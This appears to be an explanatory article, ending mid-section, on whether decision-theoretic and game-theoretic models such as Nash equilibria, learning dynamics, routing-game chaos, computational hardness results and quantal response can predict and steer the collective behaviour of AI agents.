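# Can decision-theoretic models predict and control the collective behaviour of AI agents?

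## What do decision theory and game theory say about a group of AI agents?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about facts that affect the result. Game theory extends it to several agents whose choices affect one another. Both fields were developed to study people and firms, but their mathematics assumes little about what an agent is made of, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, usually a learning algorithm or a language model with a task. When many AI agents trade, share computers or exchange messages, the group can settle into high prices or odd conventions that nobody asked for and that testing a single agent would not reveal. A model that predicted these patterns might also help designers prevent them.

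### One agent

The simplest case has one agent with a list of actions, and a world that may be in any of several states. The agent attaches a probability p(s) to each state s. A number u, the utility or payoff, represents how much the agent wants each outcome. The expected utility of an action a is the average payoff over the states, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

The theory's one rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. If success is worth 10 and failure 0, an action that succeeds three times in four has an expected utility of 7.5 and one that succeeds seven times in ten has 7.0, so the agent should take the first. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means that these numbers describe its choices, or that its builders used them as rewards in training, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

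Most AI agents act more than once, and their early actions change what they can do later. They therefore need a policy, a rule (possibly random) that turns what the agent has observed into an action. The standard model here is the Markov decision process. Each action earns a reward and moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that this problem has a single best attainable value, and that some policy that never randomises attains it. Finding that policy may take a great deal of computing.

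### Several agents

Once a second agent is present, the question of what an agent should do may have no answer. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944) illustrates this with Robinson Crusoe. Alone on the island, Crusoe controls everything that affects his result except things like the weather, which follows fixed statistical laws, so he can average over it. A trader in a market also wants to maximise a result, but other traders control some of the variables, and each of them is maximising something else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They denied that the trader could use probability to solve it as Crusoe does, because what the other traders do depends on what they expect this one to do.

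The stag hunt shows a difficulty in applying expected utility to more than one agent. Two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A stag is worth 4 to each if both go after it, and hunting it alone is worth 1. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q, the stag has an expected utility of 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q, which is more than 3 only when q is above 2/3. An agent acting alone under uncertainty would calculate the same way. But here the other hunter is making the same calculation, with a guess about the first hunter in place of q, and the definition of expected utility doesn't determine either guess.

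The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks this doesn't call for a separate theory. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), he holds that other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world", on a par with natural disasters. This works when the hunter has a definite q, because the best choice is then definite too. Garrido-Merchán states the general version, that an agent whose companions all follow fixed policies faces an ordinary Markov decision process. But Stalnaker's view leaves open where q should come from, and it is hard to apply when the companions are also learning, because the probabilities then change while the agent is estimating them.

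### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. In the basic form, the agents choose without seeing one another's choices. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of language-model agents in these terms and adds what each agent knows as a further element. Language-model agents fit the definition a little awkwardly because they act by writing text, so their list of actions has no natural end, while the classic games give each agent two actions.

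In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents A and B can each cooperate or defect. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B cooperates with probability q. A can expect 3q from cooperating and 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for any q, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. The same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all would be better off if none did, are called social dilemmas.

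A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Write πᵢ* for agent i's policy and π₋ᵢ* for everyone else's. The condition is then

uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ. Mutual defection passes, since an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Nothing else does, random policies included: an agent that cooperates with probability p would gain p(1 + q) by always defecting, so p has to be zero on both sides. Mutual cooperation fails because either agent could gain 2 by defecting.

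An equilibrium can be a poor outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two payoffs add up to 2 at the equilibrium and to 6 under mutual cooperation, and Garrido-Merchán remarks that a designer who wants agents "to reach equilibrium" has implicitly chosen the lower total. A game can also have several equilibria. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one, provided that agents may randomise, but the stag hunt has three: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 2/3.

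Agents that randomise separately can also miss outcomes that a shared signal would make possible. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If they crash, both get 0. The payoffs add up to 9 at the equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and to about 9.33 on average at the equilibrium in which each swerves with probability 2/3. Now suppose a mediator picks a pair of actions at random, with probability 1/2 for both swerving and 1/4 for each of the two pairs in which only one driver swerves, and tells each driver only their own action. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. A driver told to swerve can work out that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so obeying and disobeying both give an expected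 payoff of 14/3. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and the payoffs add up to 10.5 on average, more than at any Nash equilibrium of the game.

The mediator's scheme is a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a joint probability distribution over recommended actions such that no agent, having seen its own recommendation, can expect to gain by disobeying it if the others obey theirs. For software agents, the mediator can be as simple as a random number that they all read. A mediator doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent advised to cooperate would always do better to defect.

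### Play over time

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma when the agents play it once. In a repeated game the same agents meet again and again and can respond to what happened before. Take the policy "grim trigger": cooperate until the other agent defects, then defect for ever. Two agents that both follow it earn 3 a round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in all. An agent that breaks ranks gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

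γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

so patient agents with a memory can keep up cooperation in equilibrium. The argument needs an open-ended future. If everyone knows which round is the last, the agents have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Cooperation is only one of many outcomes that patient agents can sustain. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version of the "folk theorem" in 1986. It implies that sufficiently patient agents in this game can sustain, in equilibrium, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each agent more than 1. Garrido-Merchán concludes that "the agents reached an equilibrium" conveys almost nothing about a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A reported rate of cooperation depends on the agents' memory and on γ at least as much as on the algorithm that trained them.

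In a Markov game (also known as a stochastic game), actions change a shared state as well as earning payoffs. For example, when agents share a server, the state can be the length of its queue, and every job sent now lengthens the queue that all of them face next. In each round the agents see the state and act at the same time. Their joint action determines the payoffs and the odds of each possible next state. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a repeated game. Equilibria still exist when there are several agents, but a state no longer has a single best value as it does with one agent, because its value depends on which equilibrium the agents will play in later states. The existence of an equilibrium also does not guarantee that agents learning by trial and error will reach one.

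### What "emergent" means

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group that no agent was instructed to produce and that cannot be inferred from testing one agent alone. This definition is more useful than calling any surprising group behaviour "emergent", as people often do.

Philosophers have a stricter notion of emergence. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers systems whose small parts follow a fixed rule, and calls a large-scale feature weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". The main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which a dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours. One pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, keeps changing and scattering debris for 1,103 steps, then settles within an area of 51 by 109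 cells. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to derive this result from the rule was to run the simulation.

So an emergent pattern can be predictable, because anyone with the rule and the starting position can run a copy ahead of time. Observing many runs can also reveal regularities without any derivation. For example, counting how often a random grid soon produces a glider, a small shape that travels across the board, gives a law of the form "the probability is k". But no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary Game of Life pattern will ever settle down. And where chance or outside influence enters, the course of a single run is predictable only in principle, because a forecaster would have to know every accident in advance. Language-model agents usually pick their words partly at random and take in messages from users and websites, so predicting how often something happens over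 many runs is more realistic than predicting the course of one run.

The two definitions disagree in cases where game theory predicts a group's behaviour well. Suppose that many agents each pick the server that looked least busy a minute ago, and so all pick the same one. Testing one agent would not reveal the crowding, so it is emergent in the working sense. But if a few lines of algebra give the size of the crowd, nobody needs a simulation, which is what an equilibrium calculation tries to avoid, and Bedau's term does not apply.

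Researchers disagree about how often the attempt will succeed for large groups. The teaching material in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* recommends game theory for a few agents with a lot at stake in each encounter, and complex-systems theory for very large numbers of encounters that may each matter little. Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped that very large groups would be easier to analyse than small ones, just as a gas of 10²⁵ particles is easier to describe than a solar system of nine bodies. Mean-field models, in which each agent responds to population averages, are an attempt at this simplification. But von Neumann and Morgenstern warned that large numbers alone might not simplify the analysis, since agents can band together into a few large blocs.

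### Prediction and control

A solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, assigns a set of outcomes to each game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between treating a solution concept as advice to the players and treating it as a prediction of what they will do. Some predictions are stronger than others, and the evidence that would count against a prediction depends on its strength.

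| What the model predicts | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact outcome | Both agents defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma | One pair that does anything else |
| A set of possible outcomes | Two stag hunters end up both on stag or both on hare | A pair that settles on anything else |
| A distribution | Seven pairs of hunters in ten choose stag | Clearly different frequencies over many runs |
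| The direction of change | Cooperation becomes rarer as the reward for defecting rises | No change, or the opposite one, when only that reward varies |

Equilibrium theory often gives only a set of possible outcomes. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) describes many of the solution concepts of economics as incomplete, because several solutions can remain even when every parameter of the situation is known. All the probability falls on one outcome only when the equilibrium is unique. Otherwise, assigning probabilities to the outcomes also requires an account of how agents select among equilibria. *A Predictive Theory of Games* makes a more radical proposal, to use information theory to derive a probability distribution over the players' joint policies from the start. An analyst who needs a single forecast then picks the best one given how serious different errors would be. A set of equilibria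 can also be too large to be useful, and the standard example is the set given by the folk theorem.

Predicting whether cooperation will rise or fall takes less knowledge than predicting its level. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 6, the patience that grim trigger requires rises from 1/2 to 3/5. We can then expect less cooperation without knowing how much there was before. Strictly, the higher payoff changes only the set of equilibria, so this forecast also assumes that behaviour moves with that set. But such a forecast may be enough for a designer who only needs to know which of two rules works better.

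Controlling a group means bringing its behaviour into a desired range without dictating every action. A designer can change the payoffs, what the agents know, how much they remember, or whether they share a signal. Hao and colleagues formulate the task as finding the rules that maximise the group's total welfare, subject to the condition that no agent gains by deviating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of more than 2 on each defection is enough to make cooperating the better choice whatever the other agent does. With a fine of 1.5, an agent still does better by defecting if the other cooperates (3.5 rather than 3), but does better by cooperating if the other defects (0 rather than −0.5), so the game becomes a form of chicken. A designer who thought the original payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 4, when it was 5, would conclude that a fine of 1.5 was sufficient, and could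 end up with one agent defecting and the other cooperating when they expected both to cooperate.

When nobody knows the payoffs that precisely, a designer can watch the group and correct it as it runs. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists monitoring and stabilising groups of agents among its research priorities. This correction can work without an exact forecast, but it requires a measurement that detects problems early enough to correct them and an intervention known to move the group's behaviour in the right direction.

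## Do agents that learn settle where game theory predicts?

The definition of a Nash equilibrium leaves out how agents would reach one. The traditional answer is that they learn from experience and, whatever they do at first, "will eventually get there". *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes this as a common defence against a computational objection. Under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast method finds a Nash equilibrium in every game, even with two players. If no computer can find the equilibrium quickly, it is hard to see how a market full of computers would. The defence replaces the calculation with a learning dynamic, a rule by which agents change their policies from one round to the next based on experience.

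AI agents make a good test case because their learning rule is often software that researchers can analyse. Two rules are common. In fictitious play, each agent chooses the best response to the record of the others' past actions. In multiplicative weights, an agent multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−a × loss), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which shifts probability towards actions with smaller losses. The step size a determines how strongly the agent reacts to the latest round. As a approaches zero, multiplicative weights approaches the replicator dynamic from evolutionary biology.

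### Where the defence holds

The defence works best in a potential game, in which a single number, the potential, changes by as much as any one agent gains or loses by switching action. For example, ten drivers might choose between two identical roads, where each driver's delay is the number of cars on their road. With seven cars on one road and three on the other, a driver who switches to the emptier road cuts their delay from 7 to 4. The potential here is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 up to the number of cars on each road, added across both roads. The switch lowers it from (1 + 2 + … + 7) + (1 + 2 + 3) = 34 to (1 + … + 6) + (1 + … + 4) = 31, which matches the driver's 3-unit cut in delay. Any other switch also changes the potential by exactly the change in that driver's delay. If drivers switch one at a time, and only when it shortens their delay, the potential falls with every switch,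 so no arrangement of cars can repeat. There are only finitely many arrangements, so the drivers must eventually stop, and they can only stop at a Nash equilibrium.

Agents that share servers or network links are playing a potential game if delay depends only on load. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) note in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* that many learning dynamics reach equilibrium in potential games. They also prove that such games are extremely rare among randomly drawn games with many players, so an analyst can't assume that a given group of agents is playing one.

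In a two-player zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, the agents' average policies approach equilibrium if both agents' average regret per round approaches zero. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by always playing its best single action in hindsight. Several algorithms, including multiplicative weights with suitably shrinking steps, bring average regret to zero whatever the other agent does. Suppose that after many rounds each agent's average regret is at most ε. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two agents' policies averaged over those rounds, and U the first agent's average payoff. Because the first agent's regret is at most ε, none of its actions earns more than U + ε against ȳ. Because the second agent's regret is also at most ε, the first agent earns at least U − ε by playing x̄, whatever action the second agent takes. So when the agents play x̄ and ȳ, neither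 can gain more than 2ε by changing its policy alone, and at equilibrium that gain would be zero.

Agents' policies may never settle, even when their averages over time do. In matching pennies, one agent wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each agent keeps adjusting to the other's latest bias, and only the averages approach half heads and half tails. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that averages can converge while play cycles or is even chaotic. With some modified algorithms, such as optimistic mirror descent, the policies themselves do settle in zero-sum games.

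With more agents, or payoffs that are not opposed, low regret still guarantees something. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over the agents' actions such that, for every agent i and every fixed action a′,

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)]

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium, because each agent must choose, before it hears from the mediator, between following every recommendation and playing one action throughout. If the distribution is the frequency of each combination of actions in the record of play, the inequality means that no agent has positive regret. So if every agent's average regret tends to zero, these frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, though they may keep moving within that set.

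### Two roads

Even a potential game can go wrong when everybody reacts at once. Suppose that a very large number of drivers choose between two roads. A share x takes road one, the rest take road two, and each road's cost equals its share. All the drivers use multiplicative weights, so the new share on road one is proportional to x × exp(−ax), and the new share on road two to (1 − x) × exp(−a(1 − x)). After rescaling,

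x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) × exp(a(2x − 1)))

The equal split is the only equilibrium and also the cheapest arrangement. To find out whether learning leads there, it helps to follow the odds x/(1 − x). Each update multiplies them by exp(−a(2x − 1)), so

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(2x − 1)

Now put x = 1/2 + d, where d is a small error. The logarithm of the odds is then about 4d, and 2x − 1 is 2d. This gives 4d′ ≈ 4d − 2ad, or

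d′ ≈ (1 − a/2) × d

The error shrinks if 1 − a/2 is between −1 and 1, which means a is between 0 and 4. With a = 1, the error halves each round. With a = 3, it also halves, but the share overshoots to the other side each time. With a = 5, each small error is 1.5 times the last and on the opposite side. The swings grow until the share on road one alternates between about 14% and 86%, and the average cost per driver is about 0.75 instead of 0.5. With a = 10, more than 99% of drivers are on the same road in every round, and nearly all of them switch roads in the next.

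Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, proved that for equal roads this two-round cycle attracts almost every starting point once a is above the threshold. They also showed that if a road's cost depends on the number of cars instead of the share, a is proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the total traffic. Enough traffic will therefore push a above 4 at any fixed learning rate, however small. The earlier argument about potential games fails here because all the drivers respond to the same news in the same round, so too many leave the crowded road at once, even though each is right to leave it.

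Traffic can become chaotic when the two roads are unequal. If their costs are 0.6x and 1.4(1 − x), the roads cost the same when 70% of the drivers take road one. This equilibrium share, b, is stable only while a is below 1/(b(1 − b)), here about 4.8. Chotibut and colleagues found that as a rises further, traffic settles into a cycle of two rounds, then a cycle of four, and eventually becomes chaotic. They proved that for any b other than 1/2, a large enough a produces a cycle of three rounds. A classic theorem then implies that there are also cycles of every other length, and an uncountable set of starting points, any two of which lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. Under these conditions, a small error in measuring today's traffic can ruin a long-range forecast.

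Average traffic, however, stays at equilibrium. Each update subtracts 2a(x − b) from the logarithm of the odds, which stays within fixed bounds, so the subtractions must cancel out in the long run and the average of x − b tends to zero. An analyst who looked only at monthly averages would wrongly conclude that the drivers had learnt the equilibrium. The drivers' costs don't average out, because whenever one road is crowded, most drivers are on it. In the cycle at a = 5, a driver who stuck to either road would have an average cost of 0.5, while the others average 0.75. The others therefore have high regret, which Chotibut and colleagues showed to be proportional to the variance of x. Shrinking the steps over time eventually restores the low-regret guarantee, possibly after a very long chaotic period. If traffic keeps growing while the steps shrink, the chaos can last for ever.

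Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, extended the result to a much larger class of learning rules. They also found games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so where the agents end up depends on where they start.

The price of anarchy, the usual measure of how much selfish behaviour harms a group, is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It misses these swings because it counts only equilibria. On the two equal roads it is 1, the best possible value, yet the cost of the two-round cycle approaches twice the optimum as a grows. The gap widens when costs rise more steeply with traffic. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) sets each road's cost to its share of the drivers raised to the power p. An equal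 split then costs each driver (1/2)ᵖ and a road carrying everybody costs each driver 1, so drivers who swing together between the roads incur up to 2ᵖ times the optimal cost. The worst price of anarchy in any road network with polynomial costs of degree p grows only in proportion to p/ln p. When p is 10, 2ᵖ is 1,024 and p/ln p is about 4.3. The equal split becomes unstable at a = 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, which is 4 when p is 1. Beyond that point, learning on equal roads leads to a regular two-round cycle rather than chaos.

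A designer who knew the traffic and the cost curve could choose a step size that makes the agents settle quickly. For example, when p = 1, setting a = 2 makes the factor 1 − a/2 equal zero. Piliouras and colleagues think such tuning is fragile, because independent agents would each have to know the total traffic and how steeply costs rise, and real demand is unpredictable. This objection is weaker when one operator runs all the agents and can measure the traffic.

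### What low regret leaves open

Agents that do achieve low regret can still play badly. Suppose that two agents earn 1 each if they use the same channel, A or B, and nothing otherwise. Each can also reach either channel through a slow connection, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. The slow connection is strictly dominated, meaning that another action (the fast connection to the same channel) earns more whatever the other agent does. If both agents use slow A in odd rounds and slow B in even rounds, each earns 0.9 a round. An agent that had used fast A throughout would have averaged only 0.5, because the channels would have matched in half of the rounds. No other single action would have earned more than 0.9 a round either, so neither agent has any regret. Their record of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both play a strictly dominated action in every round.

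Piliouras and colleagues proved that this can happen even in congestion games with linear costs, and with average regret falling as fast as 1/T over T rounds. Researchers had valued low regret in these games because it limits the total cost. However, the proof uses algorithms chosen adversarially to produce the bad pattern. Multiplicative weights would not produce it, because in the channel example it would multiply the odds of slow A against fast A by exp(−0.1a) in every round, and the probability of choosing the slow connection would shrink towards zero. The result shows that low regret does not prove sensible behaviour, but it is not evidence that the common algorithms behave this way.

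Swap regret, a stricter measure, compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, such as slow A with fast A. If every agent's average swap regret tends to zero, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which never include strictly dominated actions. But low swap regret doesn't make play predictable either. Piliouras and colleagues constructed games for six agents with two actions each in which average swap regret falls at the rate 1/T and the average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, while the policies themselves move chaotically. The chaos requires two groups of three agents to start as exact mirror images of each other, which would almost never happen by chance. In simulations with tiny differences between the groups, the chaos gave way to simpler cycles, and which cycle appeared depended on the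 exact differences.

### Is there a rule that always works?

Serious doubts that a better learning rule could avoid these problems date from 1964, when Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play spirals away from the only equilibrium and into a cycle of six action pairs. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) write in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that this result upset the common belief that learning was the natural justification for Nash equilibrium. Later results ruled out whole classes of learning rules.

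Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, in work from 2003 and 2006, studied uncoupled dynamics, in which an agent's rule can depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. This is a natural assumption for agents built by rival firms. As Johnston and colleagues summarise the result, if the rules stay the same over time and use only the last round of play, no uncoupled dynamic leads to a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) in every game that has one.

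Games in which such rules fail may be unusual. Johnston and colleagues studied a simple rule in which, each round, every agent switches to its best response with some probability and otherwise repeats its last action. They considered games that have a pure equilibrium and in which no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions. The rule leads the agents to a pure equilibrium in all but a small fraction of these games, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. The theorem requires many more players than actions per player, and it gives no limit on how long the agents will take. The first condition is hard to meet with language-model agents, whose possible messages are practically unlimited.

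Milionis and colleagues dropped the limit on information and asked whether any dynamic would always converge to the Nash equilibria. They considered dynamics in which the current policies alone determine the next ones, and small changes in the current policies cause only small changes in the next. Their counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop of six segments in the four-dimensional space of policies. If every starting point flowed to the loop, and points near the loop stayed near it, the flow would in effect shrink the whole space, which has no hole, on to a loop, which has one, without tearing it. This is topologically impossible, just as it is impossible to shrink a disc on to its rim without tearing it. So for this game no such dynamic converges to exactly the Nash equilibria, however much the agents know or compute.

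Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't solve the problem. Milionis and colleagues found a family of games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which, for ε up to about 0.09, no dynamic converges, in their sense, to the policies from which nobody can gain more than ε by switching. Learning rules that use randomness can avoid this limit, and Hart and Mas-Colell had already described one that reaches approximate equilibria with probability 1.

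Biggar and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that proof, later pointed out that it depends on the loop of equilibria, which exists only because of exact numerical coincidences among the payoffs. Game theorists call such a game degenerate, and almost all games are non-degenerate. In a non-degenerate game, one convergent dynamic moves all policies straight towards a chosen Nash equilibrium, but the agents would need to know that equilibrium already. Biggar and colleagues therefore add a condition, local tractability, which requires that the agents can compute each step in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game.

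Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if a locally tractable dynamic converges to Nash equilibria in every game, then P = PPAD. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. If the conjecture is true, a practical learning rule that reached equilibrium in every game would imply a fast method for finding equilibria, which most computer scientists believe doesn't exist.

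Biggar and colleagues have a proof for the straight-line dynamic. The direction of a single step defines a line that contains the equilibrium. They describe a fast way to find any equilibrium on a given line, so an agent that could compute one step quickly could also find the equilibrium quickly. The general conjecture is harder to prove because only the individual steps have to be quick to compute. A dynamic might need exponentially many steps, in which case it could exist without contradicting the difficulty of finding equilibria. Biggar and colleagues also show that a common style of proof, in which the prover only queries the dynamic at a limited number of points, is unlikely to succeed.

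A topological obstacle can arise even without degeneracy. Piliouras (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, studies zero-sum games in which agents set continuous quantities, and relaxes the goal to reaching points where small adjustments bring no first-order gain. In one simple game, these points form a loop and one isolated point. No continuous deterministic dynamic that rests at all of these points can both make the set stable and lead to it from every starting point. The obstacle remains when the payoffs change slightly and the goal is only approximate, so it affects a whole family of games.

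### What the hardness results assume

Some of these results hold unconditionally, and others depend on unproved beliefs about computation. The latter involve the problem classes NP, RP and CLS. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with a small chance of error. CLS contains the problems in PPAD that a computer can also solve by repeated local improvement, though perhaps very slowly.

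| Result | Assumption about computation |
|---|---|
| No simple uncoupled dynamic finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one (Hart and Mas-Colell) | None |
| In one degenerate game, no dynamic converges to exactly the equilibria (Milionis and colleagues) | None |
| Learning on two unequal roads becomes chaotic at high demand (Chotibut and colleagues) | None |
| No fast method finds a Nash equilibrium in every game | P ≠ PPAD |
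| Agents cannot quickly compute the straight-line dynamic (Biggar and colleagues) | P ≠ PPAD |
| Agents cannot quickly compute a second, more elaborate convergent dynamic (Biggar and colleagues) | NP ≠ RP |
| No locally tractable convergent dynamic has an easily computed measure of progress that improves at every step (Biggar and colleagues) | PPAD ≠ CLS |

None of them assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT (deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true) takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for n variables as roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)). This is less than exponential but far more than polynomial, so it does not show that P equals PPAD, that NP equals RP or that PPAD equals CLS.

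Results about equilibria that did assume the hypothesis have lost their support, including a 2015 theorem by Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein on how long it takes to find an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff. Little has changed in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

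### Predicting where play ends up

If learning doesn't always lead to equilibrium, an analyst can try to predict where it does lead. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed in 2019 that the long-run behaviour of a learning dynamic should replace Nash equilibrium as the solution of a game. Their main tool is the chain-recurrent set. A point belongs to this set if the dynamic can return to it with the help of occasional jumps, however small the jumps must be. The set includes rest points and points on cycles. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every dynamical system on a space like the space of policies converges to its chain-recurrent set.

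On two equal roads with a = 5, this set consists of five values of x. Two are 0 and 1, where one road is empty and multiplicative weights never sends traffic back to it. The others are the equal split and the two ends of the cycle, 14% and 86%. Only the cycle is an attractor, a minimal set that all nearby points converge to. This correctly predicts that the share will alternate between 14% and 86% from almost any start. The Nash forecast of 50% is correct only on average.

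Finding the attractors of a larger game is difficult, but a simple graph gives a first approximation. The graph has a node for every combination of actions, and an arrow from one node to another if a single agent would gain by making that change. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that all lead to one another and that no arrow leaves. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two, and in matching pennies all four combinations form a single sink equilibrium. The survey *Preference graphs* (2025) describes a proof that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium.

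*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) shows that the one-to-one match researchers had hoped for between attractors and sink equilibria doesn't hold in all games, though it does in zero-sum and potential games. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (Biggar and Shames, 2023) shows that the attractor in zero-sum games depends only on how each agent ranks its options, not on the size of the payoffs. That is useful when the payoffs of AI agents are known only roughly. Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a fast test of whether a given cycle is stable, and the answer is the same for fictitious play and the replicator dynamic. They discuss a three-player game in which the agents can earn much more on the cycle than at the Nash equilibrium, so failing to settle isn't always bad for them.

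This approach yields a set of possible outcomes or, given probabilities for the starting points, a distribution over attractors. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a fast algorithm can describe the attractors of the replicator dynamic in any game, but nobody has proved it. The set of possible outcomes can be too large to be informative. In matching pennies under the replicator dynamic, every pair of policies is chain recurrent, so the approach rules out none of them.

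The forecast also depends on the choice of dynamic. The replicator dynamic describes infinitely small steps, and on the two equal roads it leads to the equal split however heavy the traffic is. Agents that learn in steps of a = 5 almost never settle there. An analyst who doesn't know the step size can still predict that, once the equal split is unstable, more traffic or faster learning will make the swings wider.

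## Do models of imperfect rationality predict how language models play?

Learning rules describe what agents do over many rounds, but a language model often plays a game only once, and it may misjudge the other agent or pick a worse action. Experimental economists saw people make the same mistakes, and they relaxed the assumption of perfect rationality in two main ways. In quantal response equilibrium, agents choose better actions more often than worse ones. In level-k reasoning, agents choose the best action given what they expect others to do, but they form those expectations by reasoning only a few steps about one another's thinking.

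### Noisy choices

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its usual form, the logit, agent i chooses action a with probability

Pᵢ(a) = exp(λ × EUᵢ(a)) / Σ exp(λ × EUᵢ(b))

where the sum runs over all of the agent's actions b. The expected utilities depend on what the other agents do, and in equilibrium every agent's formula holds at once, so each responds noisily to the others' noisy behaviour. The parameter λ measures how sharply choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. At λ = 1, an action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The number depends on the units: if the payoffs are in cents instead of dollars, the same behaviour has a λ one hundredth as large.

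An unequal version of matching pennies shows how the two equilibria differ. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects 9q from Up and 1 − q from Down. Column expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right. Both players randomise at the Nash equilibrium, so each must be indifferent between their two actions. Column is indifferent when p = 1/2, and Row is indifferent when q = 1/10. Row therefore plays Up half the time and would still do so if the 9 were a 90, because the 9 affects only how often Column plays Left.

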